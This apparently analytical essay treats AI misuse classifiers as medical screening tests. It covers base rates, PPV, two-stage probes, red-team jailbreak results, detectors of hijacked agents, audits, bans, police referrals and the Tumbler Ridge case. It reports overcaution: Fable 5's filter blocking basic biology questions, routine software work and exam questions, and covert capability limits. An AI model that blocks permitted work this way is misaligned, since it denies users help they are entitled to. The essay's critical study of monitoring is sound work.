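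Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, looked at eleven evaluations of systems for detecting when an attacker has taken over an AI agent. Attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples, and none of the evaluations varied that share. AUROC, a standard measure of detectors, is the probability that a detector gives a random attack a higher score than a random harmless case. It doesn't depend on how rare attacks are, so even a good AUROC can mislead. One of the detectors that Abbasi and colleagues built had an AUROC of 0.879. With attacks in 2% of sessions, its PPV (the share of alerts that are true) was 7.6%, or about 12 false alerts for each true one. Changing only the share of harmless sessions that resembled attacks moved the PPV between 3.9% and 11.7%.

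### Screening a riskier group

Doctors often deal with low base rates by testing only people at higher risk, and the imaginary service could do the same. Suppose it can pick out a million exchanges a day, perhaps those that mention pathogens or toxins, and that these contain 60 of the 100 dangerous ones. With the same error rates, the classifier would raise 54 true flags and about 500 false ones, for a PPV of nearly 10%. But the service would not screen the other 40 dangerous exchanges, so it would catch 54 a day instead of 90.

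The assumption about error rates is too optimistic, though, because harmless requests in a risky group look more like dangerous ones. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) measured this at Google DeepMind for cyberattacks. They compared probes, which are small classifiers that use the numbers a model computes internally while it processes text, with language models that read each prompt.

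| Result | Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier | Google's selected probe | Simple averaging probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding requests wrongly flagged | 0.3% | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Harmless security questions wrongly flagged | 14.1% | 6.7% | 11.4% |
| Plain attack requests missed | 8.6% | 8.6% | 13.7% |
| Attacks spread over several turns missed | 13.5% | 26.3% | 63.3% |
| Attacks disguised by another AI missed | 20.7% | 42.5% | 47.6% |

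Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged security questions almost fifty times as often as ordinary coding requests. Its likelihood ratio for plain attacks is about 300 when compared with ordinary coding, but only 6 or 7 when compared with harmless security work. The UK committee's *Criteria for a targeted screening programme* addresses this problem by asking for evidence of a test's accuracy from "studies in the population in which the test is being used".

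If the false positive rate among the million riskier exchanges were 0.5% instead of 0.05%, the imaginary service would raise about 5,000 false flags there and its PPV would be 1.1%. That is still six times the PPV of screening everything, but almost all the false flags would now fall on biologists and others whose work resembles the misuse the company is looking for.

### A cheap test, then a better one

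A positive result on a medical screening test normally leads to a second, more accurate test. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar arrangement at Anthropic for requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A probe scores every exchange as the model writes its answer. It adds very little computation because it reuses numbers the model has already computed. When the probe's score passes a threshold, a second classifier, built from a small Claude model, scores the prompt and the answer together. The final score is a weighted average of the two, with 55% of the weight on the probe.

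Anthropic tested this on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 in a shadow deployment, which normally means a system makes its decisions in the background without affecting users. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. On the imaginary service, those rates would mean 5.5 million escalations and 50,000 flags a day, so the second stage would clear more than 99% of what the probe sent it.

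The main benefit is that the system needs about a fortieth of the computing power of Anthropic's earlier single classifier, which read every exchange. Two stages also let the company set the probe to flag exchanges readily, since users don't notice when the second classifier checks and clears their exchange. In Google's slightly different version, Kramár and colleagues rely on the probe alone when its score is very high or very low, and consult a language model only for scores in between, about 8% of the time.

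A second stage could, in theory, also solve the problem of rare cases. Suppose the imaginary service ran its 50,090 flags past another classifier with the same error rates and completely independent mistakes. About 81 true flags and 25 false ones would survive, for a PPV of 76%. Real classifiers don't make independent mistakes, because if one wrongly flags a virologist's question, the other probably will too. Cunningham and colleagues did find that their probe and the classifier agreed less closely than two ordinary classifiers did, and that combining them worked better than using either alone. But a biopsy after a mammogram gives the doctor new evidence, while a second classifier reads the same conversation as the first and so adds no information about who is asking.

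A two-stage system can also miss more dangerous exchanges, because the second stage checks only what the first flags. If each stage catches 95% of the dangerous exchanges that reach it, the two together catch only about 90%.

#### How it compares with its predecessor

Anthropic's public summary, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, reports that refusals were 87% lower than with the original system, at 0.05% compared with 0.38%. The older figure is a weak baseline. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) gives it as an increase in refusals in a random sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19 conversations, and says the increase was not statistically significant. The paper behind the summary puts the last-generation system at 0.073% of production traffic, which makes the improvement closer to a third. Two intermediate designs flagged even less than the final one, at 0.038% and 0.036%,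 but needed far more compute.

Anthropic also paid people to attack the new system. In an estimated 1,736 hours and about 198,000 attempts, they found one serious weakness, defined as an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, which would have worked on all eight. At the last-generation system's rate, the same number of attempts would have exposed three or four serious weaknesses. Finding only one is encouraging, but the difference could be due to chance.

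The predecessor's history is another reason for caution. Over two months, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours on a prototype without finding a universal jailbreak, though the prototype refused far too many harmless questions. In February 2025 Anthropic put a less restrictive version online for a week. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it, and one found a universal jailbreak.

### A flag rate is not a false positive rate

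Anthropic's paper gives 0.05% as the share of all queries that the system refused, which is a flag rate, but the company's summary calls it the refusal rate "on harmless queries", which would be a false positive rate. The two rates are nearly equal only if almost every flag is wrong.

A flag rate does put a ceiling on the number of harmless exchanges that the system blocks. If it flags 50,000 exchanges out of 100 million, it can't have wrongly flagged more than 50,000. When true cases are rare, the false positive rate therefore can't be noticeably higher than the flag rate, which is useful for anyone worried about over-blocking. (The figure applies to Sonnet 4.5 and the weapons classifiers, and not to the much broader biology filter on Fable 5.)

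You can't tell from the flag rate how many dangerous exchanges got through. A program that flagged 0.05% of exchanges at random would have the same flag rate and would miss 99.95% of the dangerous ones. The flag rate doesn't determine the PPV either, since the 50,000 flags could all be right or all be wrong. An outside estimate of the base rate puts an upper limit on the PPV. If at most 100 of the day's exchanges are dangerous, at most 100 of the 50,000 flags can be right, so the PPV can't exceed 0.2%, however good the classifier is.

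### Looking for missed cases

Measuring sensitivity requires finding the cases that the classifier missed. Companies publish very little about the exchanges their classifiers don't flag and rely on simulated attacks instead. Cunningham and colleagues, for instance, tested their best probe on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming and found that about 1.4% of the attacks succeeded. But people who attack a system for prize money work from a set list of questions and know that a classifier is screening their messages. Real misusers may be more careless or more patient, and they may want something that isn't on the list.

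Results on one collection of prompts can also be a poor guide to results on another. For *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained classifiers on 18 collections of malicious and harmless prompts. The AUROC was 0.996 when the test prompts came from the same collections as the training prompts, but 0.912 when they came from a collection left out of training. Some collections were entirely malicious and others entirely harmless, so a classifier could do well by learning the style of each. Abbasi and colleagues found a much larger drop for detectors of hijacked agents. No detector they trained on one benchmark did better than chance on another, although one of the same designs scored 0.996 when trained and tested on the second benchmark alone.

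#### An audit that found some

An audit of Ash, a mental-health chatbot, shows how a company can look for missed cases in real traffic. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) checked 20,000 conversations for signs of suicide risk or self-harm that Ash's safety classifier had missed. The users had agreed to share their conversations for research. Several of the researchers work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash, so the company was partly evaluating its own product.

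A language model judged each conversation four times, and two psychologists read the conversations that the model flagged but the safety classifier had not. In the first batch of 10,000, a conversation counted as flagged if the model flagged it in any of the four runs. The model flagged 576 conversations, of which the classifier had already flagged 300, and the psychologists confirmed 45 of the other 276. That was more reading than the psychologists could keep up with, so in the second batch the model had to flag a conversation in at least three runs. It flagged 224, of which the classifier had already flagged 156, and the psychologists confirmed 35 of the other 68.

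So the classifier missed at least 80 real cases. Even if all 456 of its catches were correct, it found at most 85% of the true cases (456 of 536) among the conversations the judge had picked out. The chatbot itself was a good backstop, since it had offered crisis resources in 77 of the 80 missed cases.

The judge could have missed cases too, so Stamatis and colleagues drew 600 conversations at random and gave them to clinicians who didn't know what either system had decided. The clinicians found six true cases. The judge had caught all six, and Ash had offered help in all six. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for the judge's sensitivity runs from 54% to 100%. The team also calculates that at most 0.5% of all conversations contain a case in which nobody offered help. Since only about 1% of conversations contained a case at all, that limit still allows for half the cases to have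 received no offer of help.

#### Sampling when cases are much rarer

When one conversation in 100 is a true case, a random sample of 600 is just barely large enough, with six true cases expected. If the rate is one in a million, reviewers would have to read six million conversations to expect that many.

The usual remedy is to sample suspicious items more heavily and correct for it afterwards. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest does this every day to estimate how often its users see posts that break its rules. Posts with high risk scores are more likely to be sampled, but every post has some chance. Pinterest then weights each violation it finds by the inverse of its chance of selection, so a violation that had a 1-in-100 chance counts as 100.

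This helps less with very rare misuse. Suppose reviewers at the imaginary service read 10,000 of the 100,000 highest-scoring unflagged exchanges and 10,000 of the other 99.85 million. If they find two dangerous exchanges in the first sample, there are probably about 20 in that group. If they find none in the second sample, there could still be up to 30,000 in the larger group. The method is good at finding dangerous exchanges that scored just below the threshold, but almost useless for attacks with low scores. It works better when a system other than the one under test produces the score, as the judge did for Ash.

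Pinterest uses a language model to label the sampled posts, and labelling errors cause their own trouble. Dobi and colleagues point out that when 0.1% of views involve a violation, a labeller that is wrong about just 0.1% of harmless posts produces about as many false violations as real ones. If r is the labeller's sensitivity and f its false positive rate, a standard correction is

true rate = (measured rate − f) / (r − f).

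If the classifier catches 90% of misuse (r) and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless exchanges (f), a measured rate of 0.19% implies a true rate of about 0.1%. For misuse that occurs once in a million exchanges, the company would have to know f to within a fraction of one in a million, which isn't feasible. People would have to confirm each case by hand, as the psychologists did for Ash.

### How detectors compare on benchmarks

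*The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) tested how well eleven publicly available systems could tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. General language models did better than specialised safety products. GPT-4 caught about 87% of the harmful prompts and wrongly flagged 1.5% of the harmless ones. NVIDIA's NeMo, the best of the specialised products, caught nearly as many but wrongly flagged about 19%. These models are now old, but *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (2026) found the same pattern with a newer set. General models with careful instructions beat both the specialised safety models and the small, fast classifiers.

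A false positive rate of 1.5% would produce 1.5 million false flags a day on 100 million exchanges, though it may look fine in a benchmark. *ExpGuard* (2026) compares detectors more fairly by holding the false positive rate at 1% and measuring how much each one still catches. At that rate, three versions of Llama Guard, Meta's open safety classifier, caught only 23% to 38% of harmful prompts about finance, medicine and law. Anthropic's system flags 0.05% of its traffic, a twentieth of that 1%.

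Biology seems even harder. LatchBio's *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation* reports a test of six open classifiers on 33 dangerous tasks and 40 routine ones. Llama Guard 4 caught the largest share of the dangerous tasks, 76%, but it also refused 55% of the routine ones. Its likelihood ratio is about 1.4, so a flag from it is only weak evidence that a task is dangerous. It also often put tasks in the wrong category. Over repeated runs, it applied its category for weapons of mass destruction 34 times to legitimate research and 3 times to real threats.

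*BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), the benchmark from which LatchBio took these tasks, covers complete commercial systems. Individual systems refused between 7% and 74% of attempts at routine tasks and between 1% and 62% of attempts at dangerous ones. Nearly every system refused routine tasks more often than dangerous ones. The test is deliberately difficult because the wording of many tasks doesn't reveal the danger, and a classifier that failed it might still stop somebody who asks openly. The results do suggest that these systems react more to alarming words, such as the names of diseases, than to what a task would achieve.

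### Simple, safe, precise and validated

The UK National Screening Committee requires a screening test to be simple, safe, precise and validated. Misuse classifiers are simple for the user, who doesn't have to do anything, and two-stage designs have made them cheap to run. They are also safe in the sense that scoring text can't injure anyone the way an X-ray or a needle can. Any harm comes from what the company does with the score.

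Precision is more doubtful. A medical test is precise if it gives the same result when repeated on the same sample. (Machine-learning papers instead use "precision" to mean positive predictive value, or PPV.) The judge in the Ash audit was not very precise. Of the 576 conversations it flagged in the first batch, it flagged 318 in only one or two of the four runs. A probe with a fixed threshold should be more consistent on identical text, but a user who rewords a question may get a different result.

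Validation is the weakest of the four. The UK National Screening Committee's *What the UK NSC looks for when considering new screening tests* (2026) splits it into three parts. A test needs analytical validity (it detects what it should under laboratory conditions), clinical validity (it identifies the right people in the population that will take it) and clinical utility (using it improves the whole programme). Red-teaming and benchmarks provide evidence of analytical validity. There is very little public evidence of clinical validity, and outsiders can't easily supply it because, as Mariaccia and colleagues note, they have no access to the big companies' in-house monitors.

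The committee also wants to know how test values are distributed in the target population. Anthropic could presumably work this out from its month of shadow deployment, but the paper gives only two points on that distribution, the 5.5% of exchanges that the probe escalated and the 0.05% that the system flagged. It doesn't give a PPV, which would be much easier to measure than sensitivity because the company already holds every flagged exchange. If reviewers read a random 1,000 of them and published how many were truly dangerous, readers could tell whether the PPV is closer to 0.2% or 20%.

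## What happens after a flag

Three of Wilson and Jungner's ten principles concern the people who test positive. Doctors need an accepted treatment for them, facilities to diagnose and treat them, and an agreed policy on whom to treat. The UK committee wants enough staff in place before screening starts.

A woman with a suspicious mammogram has a biopsy before anyone operates, but AI companies usually block an answer as soon as a classifier flags the prompt, before anyone has checked whether the flag is correct. Skipping that check is tolerable if the user only loses an answer, but much less so if the flag leads to a police visit.

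### Six responses, in order of severity

| Response | What confirms the flag | What it can prevent | How an error gets corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Usually nothing beyond the classifiers | The model's help with one request | The user rephrases or asks elsewhere |
| Fallback | Usually nothing beyond the classifiers | The stronger model's extra help | The user rephrases, or makes do with the weaker answer |
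| Human review | Someone reads the exchange in context | Nothing directly, but it guides the next step | The reviewer dismisses the flag |
| Identity check and trusted access | Evidence of who the user is and why they are asking | Dual-use help for people who can't show a legitimate need | The user applies and supplies more documents |
| Account ban | Repeated violations or a reviewer's decision | Further use of that account | The user appeals |
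| Police referral | A deeper investigation by staff and outside experts | An attack, if the police can act in time | Police and courts look into it, but the company can't take the referral back |

### How much harm a refusal or fallback prevents

A refusal prevents harm only if the user can't get equally good help somewhere else. Let e be the share of harm that a response actually prevents, out of all the harm that the flagged true cases would otherwise have caused. Then

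harm prevented = true flags × q × e,

where q is still the chance that a true case ends in harm if nobody stops it. If refusals deter nobody from trying, e for a refusal is (s − s₀) / s, where s is an attacker's success rate with the model and s₀ the rate without it. With made-up values of 10% and 6%, a refusal prevents 40% of the harm.

Fallback still gives the user some AI help. On Fable 5, Anthropic sent flagged biology requests to Opus 5, a capable model that Anthropic says can't give a malicious user as much help. If the weaker model raised the success rate from 6% to 7%, e would drop from 40% to 30%. But if attackers could already reach 7% with a rival's model, refusal and fallback would prevent the same amount of harm, and fallback would annoy fewer people.

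The imaginary service with 100 million exchanges a day raises 90 true flags daily, or about 33,000 a year. If q is 1 in 1,000, those cases would have caused about 33 harms, and refusals with an e of 40% prevent about 13 of them. A classifier that caught every dangerous exchange would raise that to about 15, while doubling e to 80% would raise it to about 26. So a company could prevent far more harm by improving its response than by improving its classifier, though it can't easily raise e on its own, because s₀ depends on what its competitors release. No company seems to have published an estimate of e for any of its responses.

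For personal violence, e for a refusal is probably close to zero because attackers need no instructions. Only the more severe responses can do much there, and people must decide when to use them.

### Enough people to read the flags

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how trained staff read a flagged conversation together with the messages around it and the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the flag, decide that the user broke the rules, or pass the case on for closer study. This human review is closer to a diagnosis than a second classifier would be, at least when the reviewer looks beyond the exchange that raised the flag.

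Reviewing flags also takes a lot of time. If reviewers at the imaginary service spent five minutes on each of its 50,090 daily flags, they would need about 4,170 hours a day, or about 520 people reading for eight hours each. With a five-day week, the service would have to employ about 730 reviewers, before allowing for holidays or breaks. Each would read 96 exchanges per shift and find a dangerous one about every six shifts. After five days of harmless chemistry questions, a reviewer could easily miss the dangerous one.

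Five minutes is only a guess. It is more than a homework question needs and far too little for a research project that runs to thousands of messages.

The imaginary service could avoid most of this work by letting the classifier refuse requests automatically and having people review only the accounts that keep raising flags. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* describes a similar approach, in which customers who connect their own software to Claude get warnings when violations across the whole account pass a threshold.

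It isn't clear how many flags OpenAI's staff read. The company's April 2026 statement presents human assessment as the normal next step after a flag. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation*, updated a week later, says only that its team "may review flagged content". The weaker claim is more plausible for a service with hundreds of millions of users, unless the automated systems pass on very few cases. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* reports that the few people who have to go through millions of ChatGPT messages can't keep up.

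Complaints from users may run into the same shortage. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports* describes a 2025 test in which researchers used an Irish teenager's account to report 20 harmful answers from ChatGPT. They got one reply within two weeks and couldn't tell which report it was about. The test was small, and staff may have read reports they didn't answer.

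The speed of review matters as well as the volume of flags. Anthropic's misuse report describes a cloud intrusion that lasted three hours. Reviewers with half a day's backlog would not have reached it until it was over.

### Trusted access as a confirmatory test

Trusted access is the closest equivalent to a biopsy in AI screening because its identity check can reveal who is making a request, which a second classifier cannot do.

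Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives life science professionals access to Claude models with looser limits on biology. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Mythos 5.2 is available only to vetted organisations, through this programme and a parallel one for cybersecurity. Mythos 5.2 is Fable 5.2 with looser safeguards, so the same question can get a different answer depending on whether the user has been vetted.

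OpenAI has a similar scheme. *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires a verifiable identity and affiliation, authority to apply for the organisation, and a research purpose that fits the organisation's mission. The terms also cover controls against misuse by the customer's own staff, with a named person in charge. The customer must tell OpenAI within 24 hours of suspecting misuse.

Suppose 1 in 10,000 people who ask for dual-use help in biology is malicious, and that such a check passes 95% of legitimate applicants but only 10% of malicious ones. About 1 in 95,000 of those who pass would then be malicious, compared with about 1 in 560 of those who fail. The check makes it much safer to help the people who pass, but almost everyone who fails is legitimate too.

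The 10% is probably optimistic for the most dangerous people, who may have real laboratory jobs. An employment check can't detect a qualified scientist with bad intentions, or one who, like most of Biopreparat's staff, doesn't know what the work is for. Requests can also come through an intermediary. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* mentions a platform that passed requests to Claude from many life scientists, including virologists with military ties. Anthropic would have learned little about the person typing from the platform's own documents.

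Approval doesn't end the screening. By default, Anthropic keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days to monitor their use. Anthropic (2026) told a customer it had approved for cybersecurity work that ransomware and other prohibited uses would stay blocked, and that some legitimate work might still be blocked too. The approval covered one organisation's account, so it wouldn't apply to an employee who logged in through a different account. OpenAI can suspend a laboratory's access at its sole discretion and without a refund, so a wrongly suspended laboratory has little basis for contesting the decision.

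A medical committee would also ask why screening started before the confirmatory test was ready. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* says that in August 2026 the company was still building an access programme with the US government and had only just enrolled the first participants. Other professional biologists had to use its weaker Opus models. Anthropic defends its broad block on biology at launch by saying that the alternative was to keep Fable 5 from everybody for weeks or months. That is a fair point, but it becomes less convincing the longer qualified people have to wait.

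### Bans and appeals

A ban closes an account, and the company hopes it will keep the user off the service. OpenAI says it may also ban the person's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones.

Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives the number of bans, appeals and reversals for the first half of 2026. The table also includes figures from Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025), *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) and January 2026 update. The last column is calculated from these rounded figures.

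| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Overturned per 100 appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4 |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11 |

Bans rose almost eightfold in the last six months, but this doesn't mean misuse did. Anthropic also bans accounts for breaking its terms of service or for signing up from countries it doesn't serve, and it doesn't say how many bans it made for each reason. The two earlier reports mention only violations of its usage policy, so the counts may not cover the same kinds of bans.

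Reversals on appeal are only a rough guide to how many bans were wrong. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic overturned about one ban for every 270 it imposed. This probably understates the rate of wrongful bans, because some wrongly banned people never appeal and others appeal and lose. If the bans that nobody appealed were wrong as often as the appealed ones, about 1.2 million people would have lost their accounts by mistake. That is probably too high, since people who know they broke the rules have less reason to appeal. The actual number of wrongful bans could be almost anywhere between these two estimates. Some appeals may also concern bans from an earlier period or still be waiting for a decision.

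Other companies overturn their decisions much more often. Maynard calculates from EU filings that very large online platforms overturned 39.1% of the decisions that users complained about, with wide differences between platforms. Anthropic's lower rate could mean that its bans are more accurate or that its reviewers are harder to persuade. Anthropic could find out by having a second team judge a random sample of bans without knowing the first team's decisions.

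A banned Claude user can still log in to fill out an appeal form, though Anthropic warns that replies are taking longer than normal. OpenAI users can appeal by email, and the company says it "may" explain its decision and "may" reassess it. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* includes totals for government data requests and child-safety reports in the first half of 2026, but none for bans. OpenAI also files data on enforcement in the EU, but its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that the company counts warnings as suspensions of service.

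### The Tumbler Ridge case

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of a teenager who later carried out the shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The chats described gun violence, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI debated calling police about suspected Canadian shooter’s chats* (2026), which draws on reporting by the Wall Street Journal. Staff had to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. They banned the account but, after some debate, did not contact the police because they saw no "credible and imminent planning", which was the company's threshold at the time.

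On 10 February 2026 the same person, by then 18, killed her mother and stepbrother at home. She then went to a local secondary school, where she killed five children and a teacher before taking her own life (Turki, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*). When the police released her name, OpenAI discovered that she had a second ChatGPT account, which its existing system for detecting returning banned users had missed.

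Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI's safety team. On 26 February, two days after the meeting, the company's vice president of global policy wrote to Evan Solomon, the minister responsible for AI, that OpenAI had made its referral criteria more flexible (O'Leary, 2026). A user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before staff can refer the case, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult decisions. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would have referred the account under the new criteria. She also promised a direct line to the Canadian police, better detection of returning users, and regular checks on the automated systems' thresholds.

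In April OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town for not alerting the police. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient". The family of a girl who was seriously injured has sued the company for negligence.

#### Where the screening failed

In June 2025, the classifier correctly flagged one account among hundreds of millions of users, and the reviewers agreed that it broke the rules. A more sensitive classifier would not have changed that decision. The failures came in the follow-up, when staff decided against a referral and the ban didn't keep the user off ChatGPT. The classifier may also have failed on the second account, but O'Leary doesn't say what was in it or whether it raised any flags.

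OpenAI may also have failed to recheck old cases, a possibility that has had less attention. O'Leary dates the work on the new criteria to "several months ago", which suggests that it began before the killings. A laboratory that finds it has been using the wrong cut-off can retest the samples it has already cleared. OpenAI could similarly have reread the violent accounts it had recently banned without a referral, and this one might have come up. O'Leary doesn't mention any such review.

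Nobody can be sure that a referral would have saved anyone. TechCrunch also reports that the local police already knew the teenager was unstable, because they had gone to the family's home after she started a fire while on drugs. The chats might have persuaded them to act, or might only have added to a record that was already worrying. In the formula, e for this referral was above zero, but we don't know by how much.

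#### Why one case can't settle the threshold

The reviewers had to judge those chats without knowing what would happen, and presumably had to judge many other alarming accounts as well. Everyone now reads the chats knowing the outcome, which makes the case look like stronger evidence that OpenAI's threshold was too high than it is.

Suppose OpenAI banned 1,000 accounts that year with conversations as disturbing as these. If this user was the only one who went on to kill, a referral threshold low enough to include her would also have sent the police to 999 people who would have hurt nobody. If ten of the 1,000 went on to kill, the case for a lower threshold would be ten times as strong. We can't tell from the shooting alone which number is right. Because eight people died, even one killer in 1,000 might justify referral if the police respond with a quiet conversation, but not if they respond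 with an armed raid.

Doctors set the cut-off for a mammogram by looking at what happened to everyone just above and just below it, so one death from breast cancer after a clear result doesn't prove that the cut-off was wrong. OpenAI can count the accounts that fell just short of a referral, but it would need help from the police or outside researchers to learn what their owners did next.

### More than 200 police referrals

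OpenAI made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, according to Rijo (2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). That is a little more than two a day. The company has hundreds of millions of users, so it reported at most about one in a million of them.

The figure is hard to interpret without any others. As Rijo points out, OpenAI didn't say which countries or agencies received the referrals, how many led to arrests or charges, or how the total compares with earlier quarters. It's also unclear how many cases its staff considered and decided not to refer. A total of 200 could reflect careful selection from thousands of worrying accounts, or a team that only had time for 200. (OpenAI plans to publish a regular public safety report from early 2027.)

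OpenAI says the referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots and links to two news stories as evidence. One is about a cyberstalking case in Florida. The other is about a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil, whom the authorities accuse of spending two months discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which told Brazil's justice ministry. The man spent 54 days in custody before his release on 13 August with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. If he was in custody continuously, he was arrested around 20 June, so this referral wasn't one of the 200.

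The Brazilian case may well be a success, and the child may be alive because of it. But the man denies guilt, and his lawyer complains that OpenAI handed over only what he typed, not ChatGPT's replies. A court needs both sides of the conversation to distinguish a plan from a fantasy, or from a role-play that the chatbot encouraged.

Companies report suspected child abuse on a far larger scale. OpenAI sent 126,597 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such reports, in the first half of 2026. Anthropic sent 15,079, about 84% of which came from hash matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images. A match is strong evidence by itself that the flag is correct. Threats of violence can't be checked this way, so every referral depends on someone's judgment of what a stranger is likely to do.

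OpenAI has also described steps that stop short of calling the police. It may notify a teenager's parents, if their accounts are linked, when its systems and reviewers detect signs of acute distress. In April it was preparing a similar feature that would let adults name a trusted contact. These steps mainly concern users who may harm themselves. If a user seems dangerous to others, a relative might be the best person to alert, but might also be one of the first victims, as at Tumbler Ridge.

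## What false positives cost users

When misuse is rare, nearly everyone a classifier blocks has done nothing wrong, and their losses are among the harms of screening.

### Harms to people with nothing to find

Medical screening can hurt healthy people in several ways, and each has a rough counterpart in AI.

| Harm in medicine | Counterpart in AI screening |
|---|---|
| An unnecessary biopsy | Lost help: the user gets a refusal or a weaker model's answer |
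| Weeks of waiting for the all-clear | Delay: the user rewrites the request, appeals or applies for trusted access |
| Surgery for a growth that turns out to be harmless | A wrongly closed account |
| Worry and stigma | Suspicion: the company or the police treat the user as a possible attacker |
| Avoiding the doctor after a false alarm | Self-censorship: users stop asking about some subjects |
| Ignoring a lump because the last test was clear | False reassurance: someone takes an answer as proof that the request was safe |

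A refusal hurts a user to the extent that the model's answer would have been better than the best one available elsewhere. The same is true for an attacker, so a block on a model far ahead of its rivals offers the most protection but also hurts harmless users the most. If an equally good rival will answer, the block has little effect on either group.

Anthropic overturned bans on 42,000 accounts in the first half of 2026. The owners could not use their accounts while the bans were in place. A developer who had built a product on Claude would have had to explain the outage to customers.

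If false positives count towards the total that triggers Anthropic's account warnings, a toxicologist could look like a persistent offender just by asking many questions about toxicology. Users also can't contest a flag they don't know about. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with covert limits on some of its capabilities, then walked them back after AI researchers accused the company of "secret sabotage", according to Goldman (2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*).

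Self-censorship is the hardest of these harms to measure, because unasked questions don't appear in the company's records. A company could roughly estimate it by checking whether wrongly flagged users go on to ask fewer biology questions than similar users who were never wrongly flagged.

Users can be falsely reassured when a filter passes a hazardous request. One task in *BioSecBench-Refusal* is to explain how to produce and purify a protein whose sequence is in an attached file, and the prompt doesn't mention that the protein is toxic. A careless student who received a full protocol might assume the protein was harmless because a system that blocks dangerous biology had not refused. But even the strictest system in that benchmark refused only 62% of attempts at tasks with a hidden hazard, so a pass is weak evidence of safety.

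### Fable 5's biology filter

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with classifiers set to block almost all biology queries. The company expected many false positives but accepted them because misuse in biology could be catastrophic. Flagged requests went to Opus 4.8, then Anthropic's next most capable public model.

The News International's *Why Anthropic’s Mythos-class Claude Fable 5 refuses to answer basic biology questions* (2026) describes a user who asked whether the mitochondria were the powerhouse of the cell. Instead of an answer, the user got a notice that the safety measures "may flag safe, normal content as well", with a suggestion to use Opus 4.8. Questions about cancer got the same response.

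The filter also blocked work that involved hardly any biology. In *Fable is not a useful model*, Patro (2026) gives an example from his own laboratory. He maintains salmon, a widely used program for measuring gene activity, and wanted Fable 5 to help rewrite it in another programming language. The classifier immediately rejected a detailed plan he had spent some time on, although earlier Opus models had helped him convert several similar programs. He eventually finished the rewrite, so the block only delayed the project.

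Three days after the launch, the US government placed export controls on Fable and Mythos. Patro explains that Anthropic had to withdraw both models because it couldn't check every user's citizenship, but Fable was back by early July.

In its launch announcement, Anthropic reported early data in which more than 95% of Fable sessions involved no fallback. That figure covers all users and every classifier on the model, including those for cybersecurity, so a biologist can't tell from it how often the model would be available for biology.

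On 7 August Anthropic announced a retrained classifier with more detailed rules about harmless uses, which cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's testing. Anthropic expected people with everyday questions about symptoms, laboratory results or coursework to notice the difference. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked, and the company conceded that Fable "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development".

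An 85% cut can therefore affect some users much more than others. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 biology fallbacks at launch came from professional work that Anthropic still blocks, and 900 from everyday questions. An 85% cut would leave 150 fallbacks. If these included all 100 from professional work, everyday fallbacks would have dropped from 900 to 50, or by 94%, while professionals would have seen no improvement.

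The professional restrictions continued after that version of the model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* still warns that many biology and cybersecurity queries go to less capable models.

### A probe with 120 exam questions

*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an independent test from June 2026, tested Fable 5 on the first 15 questions in each of eight subjects from MMLU, a standard collection of multiple-choice exam questions for testing language models. The classifier blocked 43 of the 120 questions (36%), while Opus 4.8 answered all of them.

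The right-hand column below shows the range of true block rates that would be compatible with each result if the questions were a random sample.

| Subject | Blocked | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 | 78% to 100% |
| Virology | 11 of 15 | 45% to 92% |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 | 32% to 84% |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 | 27% to 79% |
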